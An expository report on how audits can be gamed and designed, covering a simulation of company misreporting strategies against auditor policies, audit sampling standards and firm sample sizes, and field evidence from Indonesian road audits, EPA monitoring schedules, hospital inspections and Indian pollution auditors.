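### A simulation of repeated reporting

Under some rules, including the European Union's for large online platforms, companies report figures about themselves again and again. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that does this for 12 rounds, numbered 0 to 11. In each round it reports a share between 0 and 1, which for the software company could be the proportion of changes that a second person reviewed. It also states how many cases the figure rests on, either 1,000 or 100. The true share drifts a little at random from round to round. The auditor commits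 to a complete plan first, and the company then commits to one of five reporting strategies:

- **Delay:** it reports the true share from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** it adds 0.05 to the true share in every round.
- **Cherry-pick:** it draws five noisy estimates of the share, which stand for different defensible definitions, and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** whenever the true share is below 0.40, it adds 0.05 and rests the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.
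- **Off-audit drift:** it adds 0.05 only in rounds that it knows the auditor will not audit.

The auditor follows one of five policies:

- **One-shot:** a single audit, in round 5.
- **Periodic:** an audit every third round, in rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11.
- **Scheduled-random:** audits in four rounds drawn at random, with the result of the draw published in advance.
- **Minimum sample floor:** the periodic schedule, plus a flag on any audited report that rests on fewer than 500 cases.
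- **Suspicion escalation:** audits in rounds 4 and 8, and in every later round once an audit finds a gap above 0.04.

In an audited round, the auditor learns the true share m and compares it with the reported share r, which rests on n cases. The auditor flags the report if

|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

The right-hand side is the usual 95% margin of error, which allows for sampling noise. At a reported share of 0.5, this margin is about 0.031 with 1,000 cases and about 0.098 with 100.

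The simulation is a stress test that uses only synthetic data. Burnat and Davidson chose values such as the 0.05 misreport and the tenfold drop in cases to trigger the mechanisms of interest, and did not fit them to any platform's records. The model has no payoffs or equilibrium, so it can't show that any of the strategies would benefit a company, and it doesn't estimate how common they are. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) does specify payoffs, in a game about audits that check whether an AI company has really removed people's data from a trained model. The company weighs the damage that removal does to its model against the risk of failing the audit, and the auditor weighs compliance against the cost of a more intensive inspection.

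### Two ways to escape

Burnat and Davidson prove that a fixed schedule combined with this threshold rule leaves the company two ways to misreport without being flagged. It can misreport in any round the auditor skips. Even if the auditor audits every round, the company can shrink its evidence base. A misreport of 0.05 exceeds the tolerance for 1,000 cases but falls well within the tolerance for 100, so the auditor sees the gap in every round and never flags it.

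The table gives the average round of first detection over 30 runs. A run without a detection counts as 12, and "never" means none of the runs had a detection. For attrition, the true share starts at 0.30 instead of 0.50 so that the company uses the small evidence base in every round.

| Policy | Delay | Drift | Cherry-pick | Attrition | Off-audit drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | never | never |
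| Periodic | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | never | never |
| Scheduled-random | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | never | never |
| Minimum sample floor | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | never |
| Suspicion escalation | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | never | never |

The auditor catches steady drift at the first audit, whenever it takes place. Delay is harder to catch because the true share changes only slightly over two rounds and is as likely to rise as to fall, so an old figure is often close to the current one.

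The minimum sample floor is the only policy that catches attrition, and it does so at the first audit. It rejects reports with too few cases, whatever those cases show, so it would just as reliably flag an honest company that had only 400 cases to report. Burnat and Davidson conclude that a floor needs a rule for distinguishing a company that left cases out from one that never had them. An auditor with access to an independent list of cases could tell the two apart by comparing the list with the report. The right floor also depends on the field, and 500 is only an example.

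Suspicion escalation limits how long a misreport lasts. Against drift, it detects the misreporting two rounds later than the periodic policy but then audits every round. Burnat and Davidson measure unexamined misreporting as the gap multiplied by the number of cases, summed over the unaudited rounds. Escalation halves this total, from 400 to 200. Against attrition, the gap of 0.05 triggers extra audits but is within the threshold rule's tolerance, so the auditor audits eight rounds and flags none. Against off-audit drift, escalation does worse than the periodic policy (500 compared with 400) because the company reports honestly in rounds 4 and 8, so nothing triggers the extra audits.

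Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports contained ordinary sampling noise, four periodic audits flagged it at least once in 16.5% of runs. A stricter threshold to account for the number of audits cut this to 4%, but delayed the detection of cherry-picking under periodic audits from an average of round 2.7 to round 4.2.

### Publishing the draw or keeping it private

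Off-audit drift goes undetected under all five policies, including the one with randomly drawn rounds, because the company knows the schedule before it decides when to misreport. Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw of four audit rounds secret from the company and tested two strategies it could use without knowing the schedule. A company that misreports in every round is detected in round 1.3 on average. A company that guesses which four rounds will be audited, reports honestly in those and misreports in the other eight is detected in round 2.1 on average. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

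Both strategies are greedy, however. The guessing company escapes only if it guesses all four audited rounds correctly, a chance of 1 in 495. If it misreported in only three of the 12 rounds, it would escape about 25% of the time, and if it misreported in only one, two-thirds of the time. As in the inspection game, whether a single misreport is worth a one-in-three risk of detection depends on what the company stands to gain and lose, which the simulation leaves out.

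## What sampling standards require and what audit firms do

The US and international standards on audit sampling list the factors an auditor must consider when choosing a sample size, but neither sets a number. Audit firms turn those factors into tables of sample sizes for their staff. These tables largely determine the chance that an audit would catch the software company's skipped approvals.

### The US standard

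*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, dates from 1983. Under it, the auditor first sets the tolerable deviation rate. For example, the PCAOB says a rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it. A rate of 10% or more might be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely on the control less, or will also question and observe staff. An auditor who chooses 10% for the approval rule has decided in advance to accept the control even if one change in eleven goes live without approval.

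The sample size then depends on this rate, how many deviations auditors expect, and how much risk they will accept of overrating the control. The PCAOB mentions 5% to 10% for that risk. Auditors may set the size by judgement instead of a formula, but the sample should ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical sample.

In the standard's worked example, the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and the auditor tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that this risk is unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. Accepting the control in that case would raise the risk well above the PCAOB's 5% to 10% range, so a single deviation should normally count against the control too.

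Every item should have a chance of being selected, and the auditor should "ideally" use a method that can select items from the entire period. If the company can't produce the evidence for a selected item and the auditor can't test it another way, the auditor should consider why and ordinarily count the item as a deviation. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by withholding evidence that a control failed.

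The PCAOB also states that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence, or that depend mainly on segregation of duties (dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone). If the software company's reviewers give their approval aloud, the auditor has no records to sample and must rely on asking and watching, the two weakest kinds of test. A company that loses 5% of its approval records will therefore probably have deviations in a sample of 60, while a company that never records approvals won't be sampled. The auditor can still decline to rely on the unrecorded approvals. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, which covers how auditors respond to risk, an auditor without enough evidence must set the risk that the control fails at the maximum.

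### The international standard

Most other countries adopt or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its sampling standard is ISA 530, and the FRC issues the UK version. The logic is the same as in the US, but ISA 530 has no counterpart to the 5% and 10% examples or the 60 items. The auditor can set the sample size by formula or by judgement, but the sample must be large enough to reduce sampling risk to "an acceptably low level".

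The international rule on missing evidence is stricter than the PCAOB's. It says auditors must treat an item they cannot test as a deviation, while the PCAOB says they ordinarily should. Auditors may replace a selected item only if the test does not apply to it, for example because the item is a change that the company properly cancelled before release.

ISA 530 also lets an auditor treat a deviation as an anomaly if it demonstrably does not represent the rest of the population. The FRC's text allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances" and requires extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the deviation is unrepresentative. Without this limit, auditors could dismiss almost any finding as a one-off, since a manager can usually explain a single missing approval. If several deviations share a feature, such as the same team or month, the auditor may instead extend testing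 to every item with that feature.

Under the guidance, auditors who expect an unacceptably high deviation rate will normally not test the control and will check the accounts more thoroughly instead. This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether the accounts are right, but it means that an auditor who already suspects that nobody applies the approval rule may never draw the sample that would confirm it. Auditors have less freedom to skip these tests at US companies where they also give an opinion on internal control, because that opinion requires tests of selected controls in every relevant area.

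### Sample sizes at large firms

Around 2015, Christensen and colleagues asked the sampling experts at six large international firms, including the Big Four, about their firms' policies. The answers don't show what staff did on particular audits. The five firms that gave numbers typically wanted 90% or 95% confidence, set tolerable deviation rates between 5% and 10%, and planned on finding no deviations. From these figures, Christensen and colleagues calculated samples of 22 to 59 items.

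One firm's confidence levels went as low as 60%, which the range of 22 to 59 for sample sizes does not cover. At 60% confidence and a tolerable rate of 10%, the formula for large populations gives a sample of nine. If engineers skip a required approval 5% of the time, a sample of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one skipped approval. Christensen and colleagues suggest that firms could use confidence levels this low in audits that do not include an opinion on internal control.

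Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection for tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. A larger sample would not remove a bias towards choosing tidy tickets.

The firms also differed over what to do when a deviation turned up. Two said that the auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more appeared. An expert at another firm said that its auditors typically don't, because they would probably find more deviations. Doubling the sample once helps companies that make occasional mistakes much more than those that often skip approval. Suppose an auditor tests 25 changes and, if exactly one lacks approval, tests another 25 and accepts the control if all of those were approved. A company that mistakenly misses 1% of approvals then passes 93% of the time, compared with 78% if a single deviation meant failure. For a company that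 skips 10% of approvals, the chance of passing rises only from 7% to 9%. The drawback is larger at a 5% rate, where it rises from 28% to 38%.

The FRC's 2023 review of seven firms reported sample sizes by how often a control operates. For a control that runs many times a day, sizes ranged from 10 to 60 when the auditor planned for no deviations, though firms seldom used either extreme. They used the largest samples in cases such as when a single control supported a particular claim in the accounts, and the smallest for low-risk controls from which the auditor needed little assurance. Two firms let teams plan for one deviation by testing 40 items instead of 25. Like doubling, this makes it less likely that a control with a 1% deviation rate will fail the test, reducing the chance from 22% to 6%, while a control with a 10% deviation rate still passes about 8% of the time.

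Sample sizes were much smaller for less frequent controls, and close to the AICPA's suggested 5 to 9 items for a weekly control, 2 to 4 for a monthly one and 2 for a quarterly one. The last column below gives the chance of finding at least one lapse if staff skipped the control on 25% of occasions, assuming the auditor picks at random from the whole year and recognises every lapse.

| Control operates | Occasions tested | Chance of detection |
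|---|---|---|
| Many times a day | 10–60 | 94% to over 99.9% |
| Weekly | 4–11 | 70% to 97% |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 45% to 75% |
| Quarterly | 1–3 | 25% to 75% |

An auditor who tests two months out of 12 will therefore miss three skipped months more often than not. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of them, the auditor would have to test six months. Testing two months gives that chance only if the manager skipped the control in at least eight months of the year.

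So the samples are weakest for the controls where a single lapse can matter most. A skipped monthly review of who may release software affects every release that month, while a skipped approval affects only one change. An auditor who examines only two of the year's monthly reviews can study each one closely, which makes a careless review easier to recognise, but this doesn't help detect problems in the other ten.

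For frequent controls, samples are more likely to miss low deviation rates. If engineers skip 5% of approvals, a sample of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one skipped approval, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The FRC estimated from the firms' tables that they accept broadly similar maximum deviation rates, but the two ends of the range are still far apart. At 90% confidence, a sample of 60 with no deviations rules out rates above about 4%, while a sample of 10 with none rules out only rates above about 21%.

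### Judgement behind the numbers

Six of the seven firms drew on the AICPA's statistical guide for their tests of controls, and three of those six combined it with another model. The seventh did not use a statistical basis. Some firms at first struggled to explain to the FRC how their tables followed from the underlying statistics, often because the tables were decades old. Three relied heavily on their global head offices for the explanation. A firm that struggles to explain its tables will find it hard to say when its standard sample is too small.

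The sample sizes in the tables are often minimums. Three firms listed factors that should prompt a larger sample, such as known weaknesses in how a company runs its controls, but not all firms said how much larger.

The FRC also looked at past inspection findings and at working papers from eight inspections, mostly concerning tests of individual transactions and balances. Audit teams often reduced the size of those samples because they believed that other work, such as tests of controls, had already provided assurance. They usually gave no reason for that belief, and several overestimated the assurance and so tested too few items to reach a conclusion. Two tested more items than they needed. Eight inspections are too few to show how common this is, and the FRC did not have direct access to the full audit files.

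Firms also use small fixed samples to check the lists they sample from. In one of the FRC's illustrations, a team examines 40 items to test a balance but only 15 to test whether the report behind it is complete. If 5% of the software company's changes are missing from its ticket list, a sample of 15 changes from an independent server log has a 54% chance of including at least one of the missing changes. The FRC found that confusion about the purpose of such tests was common.

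### Testing an automated control once

The software company could automatically block the release of any change that lacks a recorded approval, rather than rely on engineers' habits. The auditor can test the block by trying once to release an unapproved change. Repeating the test 25 times would add almost no evidence, because the program handles every attempt the same way.

The PCAOB reasons that entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure, so it allows auditors to use what it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline and need not repeat the test in later years if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

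The reliability of a single test depends mostly on these conditions. If someone switched the block off for 14 days, one attempt on a randomly chosen day would have only a 4% chance of revealing it. The auditor would have to find the gap in the record of changes to the system. One source the PCAOB mentions is a report of when each program in use was compiled (converted into runnable form). But if a setting stored outside the program controls the block, switching it off doesn't change the compilation date. The PCAOB warns that automated controls may depend on such files, tables and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation whose accuracy depends on its table of rates.

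After a time, the auditor should establish a new baseline, because an unchanged program can stop working when the business around it changes. In the PCAOB's example, a control built for positive amounts only fails once staff start to post credits.

A sampling error about one manual control can also affect many automated ones. At a software company, for example, the general control over program changes is largely the rule that a second person must approve each change. If engineers skip that rule on 5% of changes and the auditor tests 25, there is a 28% chance that the sample contains no violations. The auditor may then rely on every automated control that an unapproved change could have altered.

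The argument for a single test also depends on the system treating the same case the same way every time. In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revised standards on audit evidence, and one of its consultation questions concerns guidance on whether emerging technologies affect how consistently automated controls operate. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, sets out the question and the proposals.

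### Interim tests and predictable tests

An auditor who relies on a control when checking the annual accounts must have evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. If the auditor tests the control partway through the year, the further evidence the PCAOB requires depends on factors such as the length of the remaining period, the strength of the earlier results and whether the control has changed. When the auditor is giving an opinion on internal control and the risk is low, the PCAOB accepts that asking staff may be enough.

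The update matters a great deal if the lapses come late in the year. Suppose the company makes the same number of changes in each quarter, and engineers skip 20% of approvals from October to December and none before. The rate for the year is 5%, and 25 changes drawn at random from the full year have a 72% chance of including at least one skipped approval. If the auditor draws 20 changes by September and five from the last quarter, the chance is 67%. If the auditor draws all 25 by September and afterwards only asks whether anything has changed, the sample cannot include a skipped approval.

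The PCAOB also lets auditors reduce testing in later years if earlier results were good and little has changed, though they need some new evidence each year about any control they rely on. A company that enforced its rule carefully in the first year may therefore face a smaller sample in the second.

The PCAOB requires auditors to make their tests somewhat unpredictable, for example by visiting unannounced, changing the timing, testing different locations, or selecting smaller items than they usually examine. Engineers who know the auditor's usual size threshold then cannot be sure that a smaller change will go unexamined.

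However, this requirement is much looser than requiring a random draw. An auditor who tests March one year and September the next has varied the timing, but the company may work out the rotation by the third year. The rules also do not set a minimum probability that an auditor will visit any given site or examine items below any given size. In audits of internal control, the auditor may leave out sites that, even taken together, have no reasonable possibility of causing a material error in the group's accounts, so staff at a small office may correctly expect never to see an auditor.

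### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Companies that buy software or online services usually can't audit their suppliers, so they ask for a report from the supplier's auditor. A common type is SOC 2, developed by the AICPA, which covers security and, if the supplier chooses, areas such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

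A Type 1 report can miss a control that exists only on paper. For a Type 1 report on the approval rule, the auditor needs to establish only that the rule is suitable and that the company has introduced it. A company whose engineers skip half their approvals could meet both conditions. The PCAOB also distinguishes between reports with and without tests of controls for suppliers that process a company's financial data. It states that a report without these tests provides no evidence that the controls operated.

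A Type 2 report provides such evidence, but mostly from samples, so a reader needs to know how many items the auditor tested and from which list. A clean result for a monthly control may rest on tests of only two months. For suppliers of financial services, the PCAOB also tells auditors to compare the period the report covers with the date for which they need assurance. If a report ends in June and the auditor needs assurance for December, they should ask what has changed since June, and may have to do further tests if the service is important.

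### The case for small samples

Auditors can reasonably respond to the low detection rates by pointing out that they rarely depend on one sample. The PCAOB notes that the risk levels other fields use in sampling are not necessarily right for auditing, because an audit includes "many interrelated tests and sources of evidence". The auditor also gives an opinion on internal control as a whole, not on each control. The PCAOB does not require auditors to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, which is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught.

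Skipping a control doesn't always cause an error. A payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so the PCAOB expects errors to be rarer than deviations from controls.

Several small samples together can provide strong evidence about an organisation that is careless in general. If staff skip each of four separate controls 5% of the time, and the auditor draws 25 items for each, the chance that at least one sample contains a deviation is over 99%. But if the organisation enforces three of the four controls, only the fourth sample can expose the lapse, and the chance falls to 72%.

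The other evidence is also less independent than the argument suggests, because auditors do less of it once a control has passed. An appendix to *AS 2315* gives a simple model of this:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that the whole audit misses a material error. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's broad comparisons of figures miss it, and TD is the risk that tests of individual transactions miss it. The PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid, not as a complete formula.

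Suppose the auditor wants AR to be 5% and sets IR and AP to 1, the worst case. An auditor who does not rely on controls then needs transaction tests that miss a material error no more than 5% of the time. If the auditor sets CR at 30% after a clean sample, those tests can miss a material error 17% of the time, so the auditor examines fewer transactions. But if nobody actually applies the control, CR is 1 and the overall risk is 17%, more than three times what the auditor intended. If the auditor had set CR at 10%, the overall risk would be 50%.

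The defence is even weaker for controls whose failure does not show up in the accounts. An auditor can directly examine payments that staff made without approval, but a customer reading a SOC 2 report usually cannot separately test software that engineers released without review. The sample may then be most of the evidence available.

US auditors must still test transactions or balances directly in every relevant area, however strong the controls appear. The international rules may loosen. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until December 15, 2026, would clarify the role of tests of controls. According to the AUASB's summary, auditors would no longer have to test every material item directly regardless of risk. Tests of controls alone could suffice where the risk of error is not at the higher end and the controls reduce it to an acceptably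 low level. In those cases, an auditor could test a sample of 25 approvals, or of two months, without directly testing the underlying transactions. Auditors would also have to evaluate whether their evidence is reliable, including its authenticity where that matters, and judge at the end whether they have enough.

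## Experiments on how audits are timed, selected and paid for

Sampling standards let auditors pick items by hand, test at a time the organisation can guess, and be paid by the company they are checking. Researchers have measured the effects of such choices, but only the work on picking items by hand comes from accounting. The other studies cover village roads in Indonesia, air monitors in the United States, American hospitals and Indian factories.

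### Picking items by hand

Most large audit firms let staff choose items haphazardly when they test controls. Some experts accept this if the auditor takes up to twice as many items, on the theory that a larger sample makes up for unconscious preferences. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested this theory in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*. They asked 142 people to draw haphazard samples from two simulated populations, then checked whether some items appeared too often and whether the imbalance shrank as the samples grew.

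*Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), the researchers' own summary in the Journal of Accountancy, describes how final-year accounting students picked samples from two populations, items in inventory bins and a set of vouchers. Size and location influenced what the students picked. Larger samples made no statistically significant difference in one population and brought only a minor improvement in the other. Someone who favours large vouchers apparently keeps favouring them as the sample grows.

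The experiment measured what the samples contained, not whether they caught lapses. A larger sample can help catch lapses if the bias is moderate. Suppose 10% of the software company's changes lack approval, and the auditor is half as likely to pick one of these changes as any other because their tickets are untidy. A sample of 25 then has a 74% chance of including an unapproved change, compared with 93% under random selection. Doubling the sample raises the chance to 93%. But if the auditor is only a tenth as likely to pick an untidy ticket, a sample of 50 has a 42% chance. An auditor choosing by hand doesn't know which case applies, and in both cases a sample of any size understates the deviation rate.

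Auditors now choose most items from lists, not from shelves. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three experiments that each found several differences between haphazard and random samples drawn from such lists. The researchers had predicted that differences would arise from the auditor's own behaviour, since people try to save effort and to make a sample look varied, and from the appearance of the entries on the list.

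Choosing items to save effort probably makes a sample worse, but choosing them for variety can make it better. If an auditor actually spread 25 picks evenly over the year, about one every 15 days, the sample would catch a 14-day gap in a control about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for a random sample of the same size. Auditors can get that spread by selecting at fixed intervals from a random starting point, which also keeps each item's chance of selection known.

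*The Use of and Selection Biases Associated with Nonstatistical Sampling in Auditing* (Hall, Hunton and Pierce, 2000), an earlier study of the subject, deserves little weight because Bentley University concluded in 2014 that James Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 of his articles, partly because his co-authors could not supply the data or confirm how he had run the studies (Retraction Watch, *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding*, 2015). The association found no evidence that the co-authors knew of any misconduct. Hunton was not an author of the 2001 study.

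The 2001 result comes only from students working with two made-up populations of vouchers. Practising auditors may be more careful, but they are also busier and have more reason to save effort. Neither population had an owner who could tidy some of the vouchers before the auditor arrived.

### Auditing every project instead of one in 25

The best evidence on audit frequency comes from a field experiment in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800, which was more than its ordinary annual budget. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) raised that share to practically 100% in 283 randomly chosen villages and left it at 4% in the other 325. After officials in the first group had received the money, but before they started building, they learned that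 auditors would come. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other because officials in neighbouring villages talk, and those in the 4% group might otherwise have feared an audit too.

Olken measured how much money went missing independently of the government's auditors. After construction, a team of engineers dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres wide, at random places in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost in building, so the team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. Nobody told the villagers about this survey until the surveyors arrived.

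| Share of reported spending that was missing | Audit chance 4% | Audit chance 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Road and extras such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Materials for the road | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Unskilled labour for the road | 31.2% | 23.1% |

Olken's overall estimate is a reduction of about eight percentage points, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The evidence is stronger for the road and its extras combined than for the road alone, where one version of the analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points. That drop could be due to chance, as could the separate estimates for materials and labour.

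The threat of an audit seems to have reduced cheating, because the officials who cheated less did so before any auditor had corrected them. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and villages they visited only afterwards.

Almost all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. Villages reported prices accurately even when an audit was unlikely, presumably because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging.

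Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large differences, since only about 30% of households in the survey had such work. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who had been hired. Olken suggests that officials may have switched to a less convenient form of corruption, but acknowledges that those facing an audit may have wanted workers they could trust. At the software company, closer checks on approvals might similarly lead engineers to make more changes through settings files that the approval rule doesn't cover.

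About a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked receipts. Auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone.

Villages that the auditors scored higher on administration had less money missing, by 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation in the score. The auditors' scores for the physical quality of the road were not clearly related to missing money. So a village that ignored its documented controls was more likely to have lost money, but the auditors could not prove theft from a missing receipt.

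Penalties seem to have mattered too. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimate of missing spending falls to about 6%. The paradox of penalties, in which auditors respond to a harsher penalty by checking less, did not apply here because Olken had fixed the audit rate at 100%.

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit at much lower cost, and cites a 2002 study of call-centre staff by Nagin and colleagues in which extra monitoring had diminishing returns. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it can't show where the benefit levels off. It also lasted for only one project, and Olken warns that over several years villages might get to know their auditors well enough to bribe them.

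A later experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat was less encouraging. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at a group of factories, with the extra inspections assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly. The random inspections also found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose, because the regulator could use what it knew and usually picked factories it already suspected. This is compatible with the earlier result, because going from almost no chance of an audit to certainty is a much bigger change than doubling the number of inspections.

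### Letting officials choose who answers

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Project officials had to account for the money at public meetings, which ordinary villagers rarely attended because they considered it rude to come without an invitation. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In another third, the team included an anonymous comment form with the invitations. Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither approach measurably reduced the total amount missing.

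The forms did seem to help when village officials had no part in handing them out. In some villages, chosen at random, schoolchildren took the forms home, and in others neighbourhood heads distributed them. Missing spending on the road fell by five to nine percentage points in the villages that used schoolchildren, depending on the calculation, though not every estimate was statistically significant. It did not fall in the villages that used neighbourhood heads. The forms the heads handed out also came back with slightly better ratings, although more money was missing in those villages. Olken concludes that the heads gave the forms to people likely to respond favourably.

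The audited side creates this selection bias, and a larger sample of forms would not have removed it. An auditor runs the same risk when asking an engineering manager to suggest ten people to interview or to pull 25 tickets from the system. With little effort, the auditor can instead draw the names from the payroll and the tickets from the server's log.

### A published monitoring calendar

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tracks fine dust and soot at more than 1,200 sites. Most of this monitoring requires collecting filters by hand and sending them to a laboratory, so many sites measure only one day in six. In 1993, the EPA estimated that this schedule cost about $21,000 per site each year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. Each year, the EPA publishes the next year's calendar of monitoring days.

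Sampling every six days covers each day of the week equally often, so a difference between weekdays and weekends doesn't distort the results. The plan's weakness is that everyone knows the sampling dates.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over each site at about 10:30 a.m. and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, whether or not the monitor below is running. Around sites on the six-day schedule, Zou found 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

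The study was not randomised, but it is hard to think of another cause that would follow a six-day cycle. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar, and found no gap around sites that measured every day. Around six-day monitors that shut down permanently, the gap disappeared after the closure.

The gap between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 1.6%, but it was close to zero when a county's air had recently been good and more than 7% when recent readings had come close to the legal limit. Counties that break the limit face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads, so the readings were least reliable when they were most likely to determine whether a county faced these penalties. For much of the period, the limit for the finest particles was an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a 7% gap applied to ground readings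 and lasted all year, a county at 16 on unmonitored days would record about 14.9 on monitored ones and appear to comply. The true effect on ground readings could be larger or smaller, because the satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment in the morning, while the filters collect particles near the ground for 24 hours.

No single factory controls a county's air, so Zou looked for someone who could coordinate polluters. Local governments can issue public warnings that ask people to pollute less on bad days, and in 346 cities and metropolitan areas they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. The largest pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to occur in counties that had been penalised before and in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and so can presumably cut back for a day more easily.

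After a monitor shut down, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, rather than falling on the others. Polluters had been holding back for the monitor, so the unmonitored days reflected their normal conduct. Likewise, if an auditor finds the approval rule working in March, when everyone expects the audit, the other 11 months are a better guide to how the company normally works.

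Measuring every day removes the incentive to time behavior around the measurement schedule, provided that the monitor stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for signs that local operators had switched them off strategically, and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Their method is a statistical screen, so it can identify a pattern but not prove what the operators intended. The finding still supports the audit rule that an item with missing evidence should count as a deviation, since the periods without data may be the worst ones.

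### Visits without notice

A surprise visit prevents the organisation from preparing, but staff can still change what they do once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without notice, which offers a way to measure this change. Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys* describes a Harvard study of patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The study compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

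Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at U.S. hospitals*, found a drop from 6.41% to 5.93%. Their adjusted estimate for these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate.

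The number of admissions hardly changed, so hospitals did not get this result by admitting fewer patients. The improvement also seemed unrelated to what inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers think staff may have been more alert in general, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, written for Harvard Medical School. But they had data on patients, not on what doctors and nurses did differently. An outside expert quoted in The Rheumatologist asked whether hospitals had made a concerted effort to follow safe practices or whether something else explained the result.

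In the studies of roads and air pollution, Javanese officials and American polluters improved what the auditor measured, and the officials may have shifted some of their misconduct elsewhere. In the hospital study, by contrast, an outcome improved that the inspectors were not there to measure. Watching people can therefore improve parts of their work that are not being checked, at least for a week.

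This means that what an auditor sees during a visit, even a surprise one, is a poor guide to the rest of the year. A surprise visit is more useful for securing records from the weeks before it, when staff didn't know anyone was coming. For the approval rule, the auditor could copy the server's log on arrival and test the previous month's changes. This works less well for controls that leave no record, such as a nurse checking a patient's identity, because the auditor has to watch them happen.

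The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year, according to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review. Healthcare Dive reports that there would be 3,600 fewer deaths if large teaching hospitals managed this. That figure depends on staff sustaining for a year what they did for a week, which the study did not test.

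### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors may also misreport what they find. In Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. Zou cites an experiment on this system as one of the rare cases in which researchers measured pollution themselves and compared their results with the official ones.

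In that experiment, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they made several changes together:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
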